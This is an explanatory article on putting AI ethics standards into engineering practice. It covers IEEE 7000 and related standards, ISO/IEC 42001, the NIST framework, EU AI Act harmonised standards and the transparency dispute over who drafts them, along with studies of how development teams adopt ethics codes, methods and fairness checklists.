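# Putting AI ethics standards into engineering practice: human values and equitable outcomes

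## What AI ethics standards are and where they came from

An AI ethics standard is a document from a recognised standards body that sets out how people who build AI systems should handle matters such as privacy, fairness and human control. Engineers have long relied on standards for electrical safety and information security, but ethics standards are much newer. IEEE 7000, a standard on ethical concerns in system design, dates from 2021, and the first European standard supporting the EU's AI Act appeared in July 2026.

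### Principles, standards, policies and laws

People use "AI ethics guidelines" to refer to several kinds of document, and what a developer has to do depends on the kind. For example, each would have different implications for how a company that sells software for screening job applications handles the fairness of its product.

Lists of AI ethics principles state aims, and a typical entry is "AI systems should be fair." *AI Ethics in Industry* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2019) named fairness as one of four principles at the centre of academic discussion, along with transparency, accountability and responsibility. A company could sign up to the fairness principle without changing a line of code, because it doesn't specify which people to compare or on what measure.

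An AI ethics standard turns an ethical aim into specific work for a team to do. IEEE 7003, on bias in algorithms, came out in January 2025 after seven years of drafting, according to *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!*, an announcement from Horizon, the research institute where two of the working group's officers had worked. A team that follows IEEE 7003 keeps a bias profile, a record of its decisions and findings about bias through the life of the system, which outsiders can ask to see.

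A company policy binds only the company's own staff, and management can change it at will. It can also be stricter and more specific than any standard. For example, the screening company might forbid releasing any version that shortlists women at less than 80% of the rate for men.

A law binds everyone in its territory and carries penalties. Discrimination law already applies to hiring, whatever software the employer uses. Among other duties, the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, which include hiring tools, to examine training data for bias. These duties start on 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

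### Who writes standards, and how they vote

Three groups of organisations wrote most of the standards that matter for this work. The IEEE Standards Association is part of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body based in New York. ISO/IEC JTC 1 is the joint information technology committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, whose members are national standards bodies. CEN and CENELEC are private European organisations that also have national members. The European Commission asks them for standards to support EU law.

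At IEEE, individual volunteers draft the standards. Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, they first need an authorised project, and their meetings are open to all interested parties. A balloting group then votes on the draft. Its members classify themselves by interest (producer, user and so on), and no interest may make up more than a third of the group. At least 75% of members must return a ballot, and at least 75% of the votes for or against must be in favour. A vote against counts only if the voter gives reasons. The drafters must consider every comment, give reasons for rejecting any, and send substantive changes back to the voters. People without a vote can also comment during a 60-day period.

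Sarah Spiekermann, vice-chair of the IEEE 7000 working group, counts 154 experts who took part in developing the standard at some point, 34 of them as working group members (*What to Expect From IEEE 7000*, Technology and Society, 2022). They answered more than a thousand comments over three ballots. Seventy-seven people voted on publication, and 93% approved.

Spiekermann also describes the participants as self-selected. The one-third rule guards against capture by a single industry, but it cannot bring in people who never heard of the project or could not spare five years for unpaid meetings. A successful ballot shows that the voters found the procedure reasonable, but it is not evidence that the procedure leads to fairer systems. The notices in ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international edition of IEEE 7000, state that IEEE does not independently verify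 "the soundness of any judgments contained in its standards".

Countries take part in ISO through their national standards bodies. ISO accepts a new project if a simple majority of the committee's participating members agree and at least five of them offer experts. Those experts draft the standard as individuals, not as national delegates. National bodies then vote on the draft, which passes if two-thirds of the participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. ISO and IEC adopted IEEE 7000 through a shorter "fast-track procedure" in 2022, as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000.

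In Europe, too, companies and campaign groups have no vote of their own. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* requires each national member to collect and balance the opinions of interested parties in its country. A draft goes through an Enquiry, when anyone may comment, and then normally a Formal Vote. *How are standards drafted*, from SBS, which represents small businesses in standard-setting, explains that once a standard passes, every member country must adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any that conflict with it. For standards requested by the European Commission, CEN's *Voting policy* provides for two counts, one of all members and one of those from the EU and the European Economic Area. If the results differ, the second count decides.

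European AI standards ran late, so CEN and CENELEC decided that an AI draft with a positive Enquiry can skip the Formal Vote, according to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The drafters then deal with the comments in the next version. This saves time, but anyone who found a fault in the draft must wait for that version to see it addressed. A non-governmental organisation had already complained that private bodies were writing far-reaching rules without enough openness. On 25 November, the European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints against EU institutions, found no maladministration by the Commission. Two days later, the Ombudsman published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), so the complaint had some basis.

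### "Shall", "should" and the force of a standard

Standards use a few ordinary verbs in fixed senses. In IEEE 7000 (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022), "shall" marks a requirement that a team has to meet without deviation to claim conformance. "Should" marks a recommendation, "may" a permission, and "can" a possibility. Drafters do not use "must" for requirements. Suppose a standard contained the sentences "the team shall record which groups it compared" and "the team should compare selection rates by age". A team that never looked at age could still conform if it recorded which groups it did compare.

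A standard's normative text contains its requirements, while its informative text, which includes notes and many annexes, explains or advises. IEEE 7000's list of typical ethical values is in an informative annex, so it is not a compulsory checklist. Its account of how to use ethical theories to find values is also in an informative annex. IEEE publishes less binding kinds of documents as well. The *IEEE-SA Working Group Chair Quick Reference Guide* associates "should" with recommendations and "may" with guides, which suggest alternative approaches without clearly recommending one.

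Most standards are voluntary because the bodies that write them have no power to make law. IEEE describes the use of its standards as "wholly voluntary" and says that following one does not amount to complying with any regulation. A standard becomes binding when someone else requires it, such as a customer who writes it into a contract.

Under EU law, a company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A harmonised standard is one that the Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. A company may choose another way to meet the requirements, but it must then show that it meets them. CEN and CENELEC adopted their first AI Act standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, but Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its legal effect to 14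 October, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Journal. The European Parliament's researchers found the rest of the planned series still under development that month.

### Process, management system, product test

A process standard lists the tasks a project should carry out and the records they should produce. IEEE 7000, for example, guides a team from a system's first concept through to its design. A management-system standard applies to the whole organisation and covers matters such as responsibilities, documents and regular review. One example is EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents as a framework for governance, life-cycle control and documentation for organisations that provide AI systems.

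A standard with test requirements for products, by contrast, names a property, a way to measure it and often a limit. For example, a kettle's insulation has to withstand a given voltage. An equivalent for the screening software would specify which groups to compare, which number to calculate and how large a difference to allow.

Buyers can easily read too much into a claim of conformance. If the screening company conforms to a process standard, its team has done certain work. If it conforms to a management-system standard, it has an orderly way to assign and review that work. Neither kind of conformance shows how many qualified applicants the software turns away. IEEE 7000 states that using the standard "cannot guarantee" an ethical system, since the result depends on the moral capabilities and choices of its users. It also gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for fairness.

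### What engineers mean by a human value

In *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) define a value as a conception of the desirable that influences which means and ends people choose. They blame twentieth-century economics for reducing the word to profit, and use it in its older sense of worth or importance in its own right. IEEE 7000 lists transparency, sustainability, privacy, fairness and accountability as examples, alongside the efficiency and effectiveness that engineers already consider.

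Values in this sense differ from preferences, needs and commercial value. Spiekermann and Winkler argue that privacy remains a value even if a chief executive thinks it outdated, and customers can still care about it. Many users feel no need for transparency, and a job applicant may never wonder how the software ranked the applications, but transparency is still at stake. Faster screening is worth money to the employer, but that does not determine whether applicants get a fair hearing.

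The definition involves a philosophical dispute about what values are. Spiekermann and Winkler follow material value-ethics, a school founded on the work of the German philosopher Max Scheler, and hold that values exist independently of anyone's opinion, rather like the principles of geometry. Value sensitive design, an older research programme on values in computing, takes a value to be whatever a person or group considers important in life. A good survey could in principle settle which values people hold in that sense, whereas on Scheler's view a whole user base could be mistaken. But Spiekermann and Winkler also think that people reach values more through "emotional intuition" than through any objective measure, so two conscientious teams might list different values for the same product and have no objective way to decide between them. A team can probably use IEEE 7000 without taking a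 side, because it has to gather values from stakeholders either way.

### Equitable outcomes and equal treatment

Equal treatment means applying the same rule to everyone. Outcomes are equitable when a system's makers can justify how its benefits, burdens and errors fall on different groups, given those groups' circumstances. A system can have one without the other. Suppose the screening software rejects every applicant with a career gap of more than a year, and 30 of 100 women and 10 of 100 men have such a gap, mostly from looking after children. The rule is the same for everyone, but 70 women pass compared with 90 men. If career gaps are a poor predictor of how well someone will work, the software is rejecting capable women because they took time off to look after children.

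Equal numbers do not guarantee an equitable result either. The company could even out the shortlist by adding women at random, but that would pass over better-qualified women and leave the faulty rule in place. An equitable result sometimes requires treating people differently, as when a blind applicant gets a version of a test that works with a screen reader. Calculation alone cannot settle whether such adjustments are fair. People who think fairness means one rule for everybody will object to some of them, particularly those based on race or sex, which discrimination law in many countries restricts.

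### From value sensitive design to the 7000 series

Value sensitive design began in the 1990s, when computing researchers proposed that designers consider human values from the start. They also drew attention to indirect stakeholders, people affected by a system they rarely or never use. Spiekermann and Winkler acknowledge value sensitive design as the main predecessor of their own approach, which fed into IEEE 7000. They claim to have added the use of ethical theories to find values, a detailed path from values to system requirements, and a call for companies to rebuild their whole innovation process around values. In *Value based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (2022), they add that their process is traceable and replicable in a way the older one was not. This is an insider's comparison, since Spiekermann wrote the first draft of the standard.

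Institutional work on AI ethics standards began in April 2016, when IEEE launched a Global Initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems. Its main publication, *Ethically Aligned Design*, urged technologists to put ethical considerations first; an early version came out that December and a full edition in 2019. IEEE developed the 7000 series of standards over the same period. Work on IEEE 7000 began in 2016, and the working group decided early against a preset list of values, largely because of value sensitive design. Spiekermann later argued that such lists miss what matters in a particular setting, since the values relevant to a voice assistant, for example, can differ completely between cultures.

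Most organisations nonetheless produced lists between 2016 and 2020. Google, Intel and Microsoft published guidelines or principles, several governments wrote reports, and an EU expert group presented its guidelines in April 2019. Vakkuri and colleagues considered *Ethically Aligned Design* perhaps the most prominent of these documents, but thought industry was unlikely to adopt it on a large scale. They cited a 2018 study that found the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics had little effect on developers' behaviour. Their own interviews support this doubt, though they covered only eight people at three companies building health software. The developers speculated about the social effects of their systems but had no means to address them.

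The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt gave the best-known explanation of why principles are not enough in the 2019 article *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*. Mittelstadt argued that AI ethics had borrowed its principles from medicine without the conditions that make them work there. Doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health and owe them a duty of loyalty. They also have a long professional history with settled norms, tested methods for turning principles into practice, and courts and licensing boards that hold them accountable. AI developers lacked all of this. Agreement on a word like "fairness" could also hide deep disagreement about what it requires.

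Standards supply part of what Mittelstadt found missing. IEEE 7000 offers a method, though its drafters could not call it proven, and the AI Act and its harmonised standards add some legal accountability. The missing duty of loyalty is harder to write into a standard, because the screening company's customer is the employer and no clause can make the company's relationship with a job applicant like a doctor's with a patient.

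## Which standards exist and what each asks about human values

At least eight published documents give companies guidance on human values in AI systems. Under IEEE 7000, a team identifies which values its product affects. Other documents describe how to work on a single concern, such as transparency or bias. A few cover how to run a whole organisation or simply explain the issues. Even a good document can be of little use to a team that has a different problem or has already finished its design.

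### Finding the values: IEEE 7000

A team using IEEE 7000-2021 describes how people will use its system, gathers values from those the system affects, ranks those values and writes requirements that serve them. It then looks for risks to the values and designs controls. IEEE (2021) presents the standard as suitable for organisations of any size and with any development process, but limits it to the concept exploration and development stages. A company that has sold its screening software for years would have to reopen the design to benefit much from the standard.

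The work produces records that should let an outsider trace a value such as privacy to the requirements that protect it, and then to the design features that resulted from them. IEEE offers the PDF for free. ISO sells its own edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000:2022, which a team needs only if a contract specifies it.

### Starting from a named concern

IEEE 7001-2021 defines levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, that a team can use to grade a system for each of several groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. At a low level, users get written information about how the system works. At higher levels, they can ask the system why it just did something and, higher still, what it would do in another situation. The screening software could score well for recruiters, who are its users, and get a zero for applicants, who count as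 members of the public. A completed assessment would make that gap obvious. A high score doesn't guarantee fairness, because a system can give a clear explanation of an unfair decision.

IEEE 7010-2020 concerns well-being, which it divides into twelve domains, including health, work, community and satisfaction with life. The team works out which domains its product might affect, consults users and other affected people, picks indicators, collects data over time and changes the product in response. For the screening software, the indicators might be how stressful applicants found the process and whether recruiters' work got better or worse. These data come closer to showing what happened to people than a file of requirements does. However, the process is slow, and it is hard to tell which effects the software caused, because a rejected applicant's satisfaction with life also depends on many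 other things.

Two documents deal with bias. Teams that follow IEEE 7003-2024 produce the bias profile, and the standard includes guidance on stating the uses for which they designed and validated their algorithm (IEEE, 2025). ISO/IEC TS 12791:2024 collects techniques for treating unwanted bias in machine-learning systems that classify cases or predict a number, so it suits a model that scores CVs better than a chatbot that writes free text. A team that followed only these two documents could build a screening tool that has similar error rates for men and women but analyses applicants' video interviews without telling them. The team would need another way to find that privacy problem.

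### Whole organisations and background reading

ISO/IEC 42001:2023 sets requirements for an AI management system. An organisation that adopts it writes an AI policy, assesses risks, considers the effects of its systems on individuals and society, and selects controls from an annex. It must justify any control it leaves out. Another annex lists fairness, privacy and transparency as possible objectives, but that annex is not mandatory, so a certified company need not have adopted any of them. The certificate is the main attraction for many companies, because auditors offer it widely and corporate buyers recognise it.

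ISO/IEC TR 24368:2022 surveys ethical and societal concerns about AI, with themes such as human control, labour practices and respect for the rule of law. It is a technical report, a type of ISO document that contains no requirements, so nobody can conform to it. A team new to ethics can use it to get a shared vocabulary and to check whether its own list of values is missing anything obvious.

The AI Risk Management Framework comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, and is free and voluntary. Version 1.0, from January 2023, divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, one of which is "fair – with harmful bias managed". Each organisation decides how much risk to accept and what to do when the characteristics conflict. A company could therefore say it uses the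 framework whether it has produced a thorough set of tests or a few pages of policy.

| Document | Who names the values | Evidence it leaves | Free? | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000-2021 | The team, with stakeholders | Records linking values to requirements and risks | Yes (the ISO edition costs money) | An assessor can check its requirements |
| IEEE 7001-2021 | The standard: transparency | Transparency level for each group | Yes | An assessor can check the levels |
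| IEEE 7003-2024 | The standard: freedom from unwanted bias | Bias profile | Yes | An assessor can check its requirements |
| IEEE 7010-2020 | The standard gives domains of well-being; the team picks indicators | Well-being data over time | Yes | Recommendations only |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | The organisation, with suggested objectives | Policies, impact assessments, chosen controls, audits | Usually not | Yes, widely offered |
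| ISO/IEC TR 24368:2022 | The report lists themes | None | Usually not | No requirements to certify |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791:2024 | The specification: freedom from unwanted bias | Record of bias treatment | Usually not | Not meant for it |
| NIST framework 1.0 | The framework lists seven characteristics | Whatever the organisation decides to document | Yes | NIST issues no certificates |

### The order to revise the NIST framework

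In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework. In version 1.0, diversity, equity and inclusion come up mainly under "govern", where organisations are to prioritise workforce diversity when managing AI risks. NIST could delete that passage and keep both the fairness characteristic and the advice to evaluate bias and document the results. The edits could also go much further, because version 1.0 explains fairness as including concerns for "equality and equity".

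The plan set no deadline for the revision. A team that relies on the framework should check NIST's website for the current version and record the version number, because an auditor may otherwise compare its work with a different text. The version may also matter in court. Under a 2025 Texas law, substantial compliance with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile, or with another recognised framework, counts towards a company's defence. Changes to the framework do not alter discrimination law.

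### The European position in late 2026

None of the eight documents gives a company the legal presumption that it meets the AI Act. By October 2026 only EN 18286 gave such a presumption, through what Digital Policy Alert identifies as Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The presumption covers the Act's Article 17, which requires makers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. A maker still has to show by other means that it has examined its training data and provided for human oversight.

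Many companies had hoped that ISO/IEC 42001 would satisfy Article 17 of the EU AI Act. The Commission assessed the standard and rejected it for this purpose because it and the Act differ fundamentally on what "risk" means and what the management system is for. According to a comparison in *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) from BSI, Britain's national standards body, ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities, and its data management controls are optional. BSI does not regard EN 18286 as a replacement for ISO/IEC 42001, and a company already certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can probably reuse much of the work.

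The standard that matters most for equitable outcomes, prEN 18283 on bias, is still a draft, as the "pr" in its name indicates. It went out for public comment in October, according to *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026). A team can learn from it, but following it has no legal effect yet, and it may change in response to the comments.

The European Parliament's researchers record that the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. Legislators gave the missing standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

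Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, six days before most of those rules would have applied. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

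The Omnibus also affects bias testing. To compare how software treats ethnic groups, a company needs to know applicants' ethnicity, and data protection law restricts the use of such data. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus widens the legal basis for some processing of this kind. This removes one common reason for not testing, though a team still needs legal advice about its own case.

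By October 2026, the Commission had requested no standards for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It points companies to a Code of Practice instead. Signing the code can help a model's maker comply, but it does not bring the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard does.

### The dispute over who writes the rules

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, made the complaint that led to the European Ombudsman's inquiry. It started from two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016) the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in access to them. The group argued that the process of writing these standards should therefore be open too. It asked for the experts' affiliations, the minutes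 and the working documents to be made public, and for consultants to name their clients. It also said a few large companies dominated the work.

This stems from an objection to letting engineers settle questions of rights at all. Napolitano gives the example of job advertisements on Facebook in France. The platform's algorithm showed advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and advertisements for mechanics 6% of the time, although the advertisers had not targeted either sex. Meta, which owns Facebook, said its algorithms are meant to reach the people most interested. France's equalities regulator found discrimination. An engineer can measure the gap, but deciding whether people's interests justify it means deciding what society owes to men and women. A bias standard will influence how thousands of companies make that decision.

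The European Commission denies that it has handed such questions over. The Act sets out what companies must achieve, and officials compare each standard with it before citing the standard in the Official Journal. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said that seven of its officials observe the committee, JTC 21, without voting or drafting. A dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems, including requirements with the wrong level of detail. Member states and the European Parliament can also formally object to a standard after it is cited.

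Officials use a checklist for these reviews, and two of its criteria are hard to reconcile for bias. A standard should avoid interpreting the law, and it should leave no room for arbitrary choices. A standard that tells companies how to decide which differences between groups are acceptable can hardly avoid interpreting what the Act means by bias. If the standard instead leaves that decision to companies, it leaves room for choices that some people will find arbitrary.

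On the balance among JTC 21's experts, the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of them. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) had told the campaign group that far more rights experts were taking part than for other product safety laws. Other evidence supports the Commission's account. Small Business Standards convenes the working group that produced EN 18286, and the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to that standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Smith counts 17 organisations that can comment on drafts as partners or liaisons, including the European network of equality bodies.

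A headcount is weak evidence of influence, though. A company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting for years, while a charity's expert may manage one in five. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000, and those sums cover standards of every kind. The Commission acknowledges that such groups struggle with the length and cost of the process. It is also unclear how many of the "independents" are consultants with industry clients. The campaign group wanted to know this, but the Commission could not have told it because the only affiliation shown on the committee's online platform is the national body that appointed each expert.

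In an annex to the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, CEN and CENELEC said they had done more than usual to inform people about their work on AI. They pointed to a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers. This is more openness than most standards get. But their rules restrict working documents to participating bodies, so outsiders still see a text only at the public enquiry, after its main choices have been made.

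The Commission defended the secrecy by arguing that the Court's rulings do not apply to drafts, which are not yet law, and that releasing preparatory papers would hurt the standards bodies commercially, since they earn part of their income by selling documents. It also rejected the conflict-of-interest rules it applies to its own expert groups, because they would exclude the AI companies whose knowledge the committee needs. The concern about excluding companies is valid, but requiring experts to name their employers would not exclude anyone. Publishing the committee members' names would not reduce the standards bodies' sales either, because they do not sell membership lists.

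According to the European Ombudsman's decision *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and its review of the finished standards was meaningful. The decision nonetheless encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more open procedures and made several suggestions. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, publicly presented this as a request. An Ombudsman cannot compel anyone, and the Commission says private organisations' internal rules are their own affair, so change will probably depend on how far the Commission is willing to use its position as the customer for these standards.

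The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has proposed a central hub to support civil society's participation. It also suggests that the Commission write "common specifications", official rules to cover rights where the standards fall short. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

As a result of the court cases, the Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that have become part of EU law, which now include EN 18286. A company should in principle be able to ask for the text without buying it, which is useful to small companies.

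### Choosing for three kinds of team

A team should first find out what the law requires of its product, then what its customers' contracts require. If those requirements leave a choice, the team should consider how far along the design is. A team that hasn't built anything yet can look for values broadly, while one with a finished product will usually get more from a document about a concern it already knows it has.

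Suppose a five-person start-up is designing an app that helps people who live alone stay in touch with their carers. Once it has checked that the app is not a high-risk system or a medical device, IEEE 7000 is the natural choice. The standard is free, nothing is built yet, and the founders probably do not know whether users will care most about privacy, independence or not being a burden. The team may be too small to carry out every task in the standard, but it can still use it as a guide, provided it does not claim conformance. If the work shows that users need to understand the app's alerts, the team can add IEEE 7001 for the alerts. ISO/IEC 42001 can wait until a customer asks for a certificate.

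A supplier of a hiring tool in the EU has less freedom, because the European Commission lists CV-sorting software as high-risk. A provider can sometimes declare that its system is not high-risk, but the AI Act doesn't allow this for systems that profile individuals, such as tools that rank applicants. The supplier should plan to comply by 2 December 2027 and base its quality management system on EN 18286. A version already on the market by then may get a grace period, but this ends when its design changes significantly, so a supplier that updates its product often should not count on it.

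For bias, the supplier can start on IEEE 7003 now and follow the draft prEN 18283 as it develops. Both call for a bias profile, so little of the work should be wasted. The supplier can comment on the draft through its national standards body while the enquiry is open. Napolitano points out that most systems of this type need no outside audit before release. The supplier will therefore be judging its own work, so it would be wise to have someone outside the development team check the bias tests. Customers may also ask for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which can help with sales but does not replace EN 18286.

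A firm that builds on another company's language model usually cannot inspect the training data or change how the model was made, but it does control how the model is used. If it turns the model into a tool for ranking job applicants, it is supplying a hiring tool, and the European duties apply to it even though another company trained the model. The model maker's signature on the Code of Practice covers only the maker's duties.

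If the use is not high-risk, such as a chatbot that answers questions about gas bills, the NIST framework is a good place to start. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI covers components from other companies and risks such as confident false answers. The firm should get the model maker's documentation and test the whole product with its own customers' questions, including those from people who write poor English or are behind with their payments. IEEE 7000 can help with the decisions the firm still has to make itself, such as when the chatbot hands over to a person. The firm should repeat the tests whenever the maker updates the model, because an update can change the chatbot's answers even if the firm hasn't changed its own code.

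## Preparing a development team to use the guidance

A company can get nothing from a suitable standard if its developers have no time to follow the procedure or no authority to change the product. The introduction to IEEE 7000 therefore lists five conditions that an organisation must meet.

### What to arrange before the first workshop

Spiekermann and Winkler quote the five conditions in their account of the method. The table pairs each condition with an example for the screening company and a problem that tends to appear where the condition is missing. The problems come from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people doing "responsible AI" work, the industry's usual name for work on fairness, privacy, transparency and similar concerns. The review was not designed to test IEEE 7000's conditions, so the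 problems match them only loosely.

| Condition in IEEE 7000 | At the screening company | What tends to happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness to include a wide group of stakeholders | Recruit and pay job applicants, including some the software rejected | Attempts to consult outside experts fail because the budget is too small or the timetables clash |
| An open, transparent and inclusive project culture | Let anyone on the project raise a concern, including contractors who label data | Labellers notice biased instructions but have few ways to report them |
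| A commitment to quality | Record why the team chose each input and each measure | The team struggles to explain the system's results later |
| Dedication to ethical values from the top | Name a senior manager who will defend the work when it delays a release | Leaders resist work that costs money or holds up a launch |
| Enough time and resources to define ethical requirements | Put the hours into the project plan | Checks for bias stay superficial |

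Support from the top probably matters most, since managers decide how much time the team gets and whether its findings can delay a release.

IEEE 7000 also creates the role of Value Lead, who guides the team and its stakeholders as they work out which values are at stake, and helps engineers and managers understand each other. According to Spiekermann and Winkler, a Value Lead should know moral philosophy, the details of principles such as privacy, and a good deal about system development. Few people know all of this, so a small company may have to pair one of its developers with an outside adviser. The standard states that the Value Lead is not "the person in charge of ethics", because developers, product managers and executives share the work. If they didn't, a developer who notices that the software rejects people with career gaps could leave the problem to the Value Lead, who may not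 know how the ranking works.

The first workshop should happen before management settles the product's business purpose. At a telemedicine company that started later, managers were reluctant to change course. A company can apply the method to an existing product, but it should expect to invest heavily, since the results often call for a different architecture. Suppliers also have to be ready to give the team access to their systems.

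Before the workshop, the screening company should know who can approve a change to the design and who can delay a release. Otherwise, the participants may list concerns that nobody in the room can act on. The company should also write a short description of what the software does and whom it affects, so that applicants can take part without technical knowledge.

Developers will also need some training. More than 120 of the papers in the review found that even people assigned to responsible AI work often lacked the expertise for it. For example, Deng and colleagues describe developers who tried to remove bias by deleting the data on people's sex. This would achieve little at the screening company, because the software could still reject women for their career gaps.

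### Why publishing guidance is not enough

Many organisations introduce ethics guidance by publishing it and asking staff to read it. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this approach with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. They recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer, and chose what to do in 11 situations. In one, they could download data to a personal drive to work at home, or stay late at the office. The researchers told about half the participants that the company had strong ethical standards. They told the others that it followed the ACM code, and showed them a short version with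 a link to the full text.

The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in any of the 11 situations, among either students or professionals. On the question about the personal drive, 27 of the 29 students who saw the code chose to stay late, as did 32 of the 34 who did not. The result held when the researchers left out students who had barely looked at the material.

The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect because the groups were small and the comparison group had also heard that the company had strong ethical standards. Participants read the code only once, without training or discussion. Several earlier studies in other fields had found fewer unethical decisions where people had a code. The experiment therefore does not show that codes never work, but a company should not expect much from just circulating one.

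In an announcement from NC State (2018), the researchers' university, Murphy-Hill asked what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour. A side finding of the experiment suggests that knowing about real cases may help. One of the situations resembled the "Dieselgate" scandal, in which Volkswagen's software cut some diesel cars' emissions only when it detected an official test. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal, and none of them was willing to write such software. Students who did not mention it were more likely to be willing (p = 0.013). Perhaps those who mentioned it had learned something from the story that they could not have learned from a code of ethics, though students who follow the news may also differ from their classmates in other ways.

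Interviews from the same period show that published principles had barely reached companies. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, spoke to six people at five companies, from firms with fewer than 25 employees to a consultancy with more than 100,000. All six agreed that ethics was useful to their organisation, but said that their AI development practices did not take it into account.

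The word "ethics" accounts for part of this. The same people documented their code, checked their training data and cut features to make their systems more predictable, but they did not think of this as ethics. A larger problem was that they thought of harm mainly as physical injury, paid little attention to social effects, and left the main responsibility with users. A developer with this outlook could easily see nothing wrong with software that unfairly rejects job applicants. Regulation did not always help. The one interviewee who worked on healthcare software reported thinking about ethics less because the rules already covered so much. Six interviews are too few to show how common any of this was.

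### Trying out methods and checklists

Requiring a team to use an ethics method can get results, at least while the requirement lasts. Vakkuri and Kemell (2019), in *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, tested RESOLVEDD, a nine-step procedure for working through ethical problems at work. Five teams of four or five students at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland had to use it while they designed futuristic products in a ten-week course. The teams had two lectures on the method, step-by-step instructions and regular sessions with the teachers. The researchers interviewed each team after the course.

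The students disliked the method, RESOLVEDD. One team admitted that it remembered RESOLVEDD only after it had designed something. That team found ordinary conversation more useful, and then fitted what it had discussed into the nine steps to satisfy the course requirement. Even so, the method produced a written record of decisions and reasons, and the teams discussed misuse and job losses. One team decided to add biometric registration to its vehicle so that only the owner could use it. The method helped less with accountability, since the teams either assigned it to the user or could not explain who would be accountable.

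None of the teams wanted to keep using RESOLVEDD, and Vakkuri and Kemell conclude that this kind of commitment ends when the outside pressure does. They did not follow the students into later projects, so their conclusion rests on what the teams said at the end of the course. The study had no comparison group, and they acknowledge that any other method might have worked as well. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the conversations, so a manager who makes a method compulsory should probably protect the time for discussion and keep the form short.

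Checklists are less demanding than a nine-step method. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020) describes how Madaio, Stark and colleagues developed an AI fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They held 14 interviews and drafted a checklist covering six stages, from the first idea for a system to its development after launch. They then ran 27 workshops with 38 of the practitioners, who suggested changes and marked which items would be easy or hard to carry out. In the second round of workshops, participants also commented on storyboards showing how a team might use the checklist.

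These practitioners described fairness work as improvised and dependent on a few passionate individuals. They thought a checklist could give such people some official backing if it fitted the team's existing way of working and the company's culture supported it. Aviation shows the risk of neglecting these conditions. Aircraft manufacturers often wrote the checklists, and airlines seldom adapted them. In the 1980s, airline pilots skipped or merged items when other checks seemed to cover the same ground, and several crashes followed.

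Madaio and colleagues think structural engineering may be a better model for AI. Structural engineers use checklists to make sure the right people have discussed the risks, many of which nobody could list in advance. The team at the screening company could answer "Have you tested for bias?" with a quick yes, but it would need to talk through "Which applicants might the software misjudge, and who has checked?"

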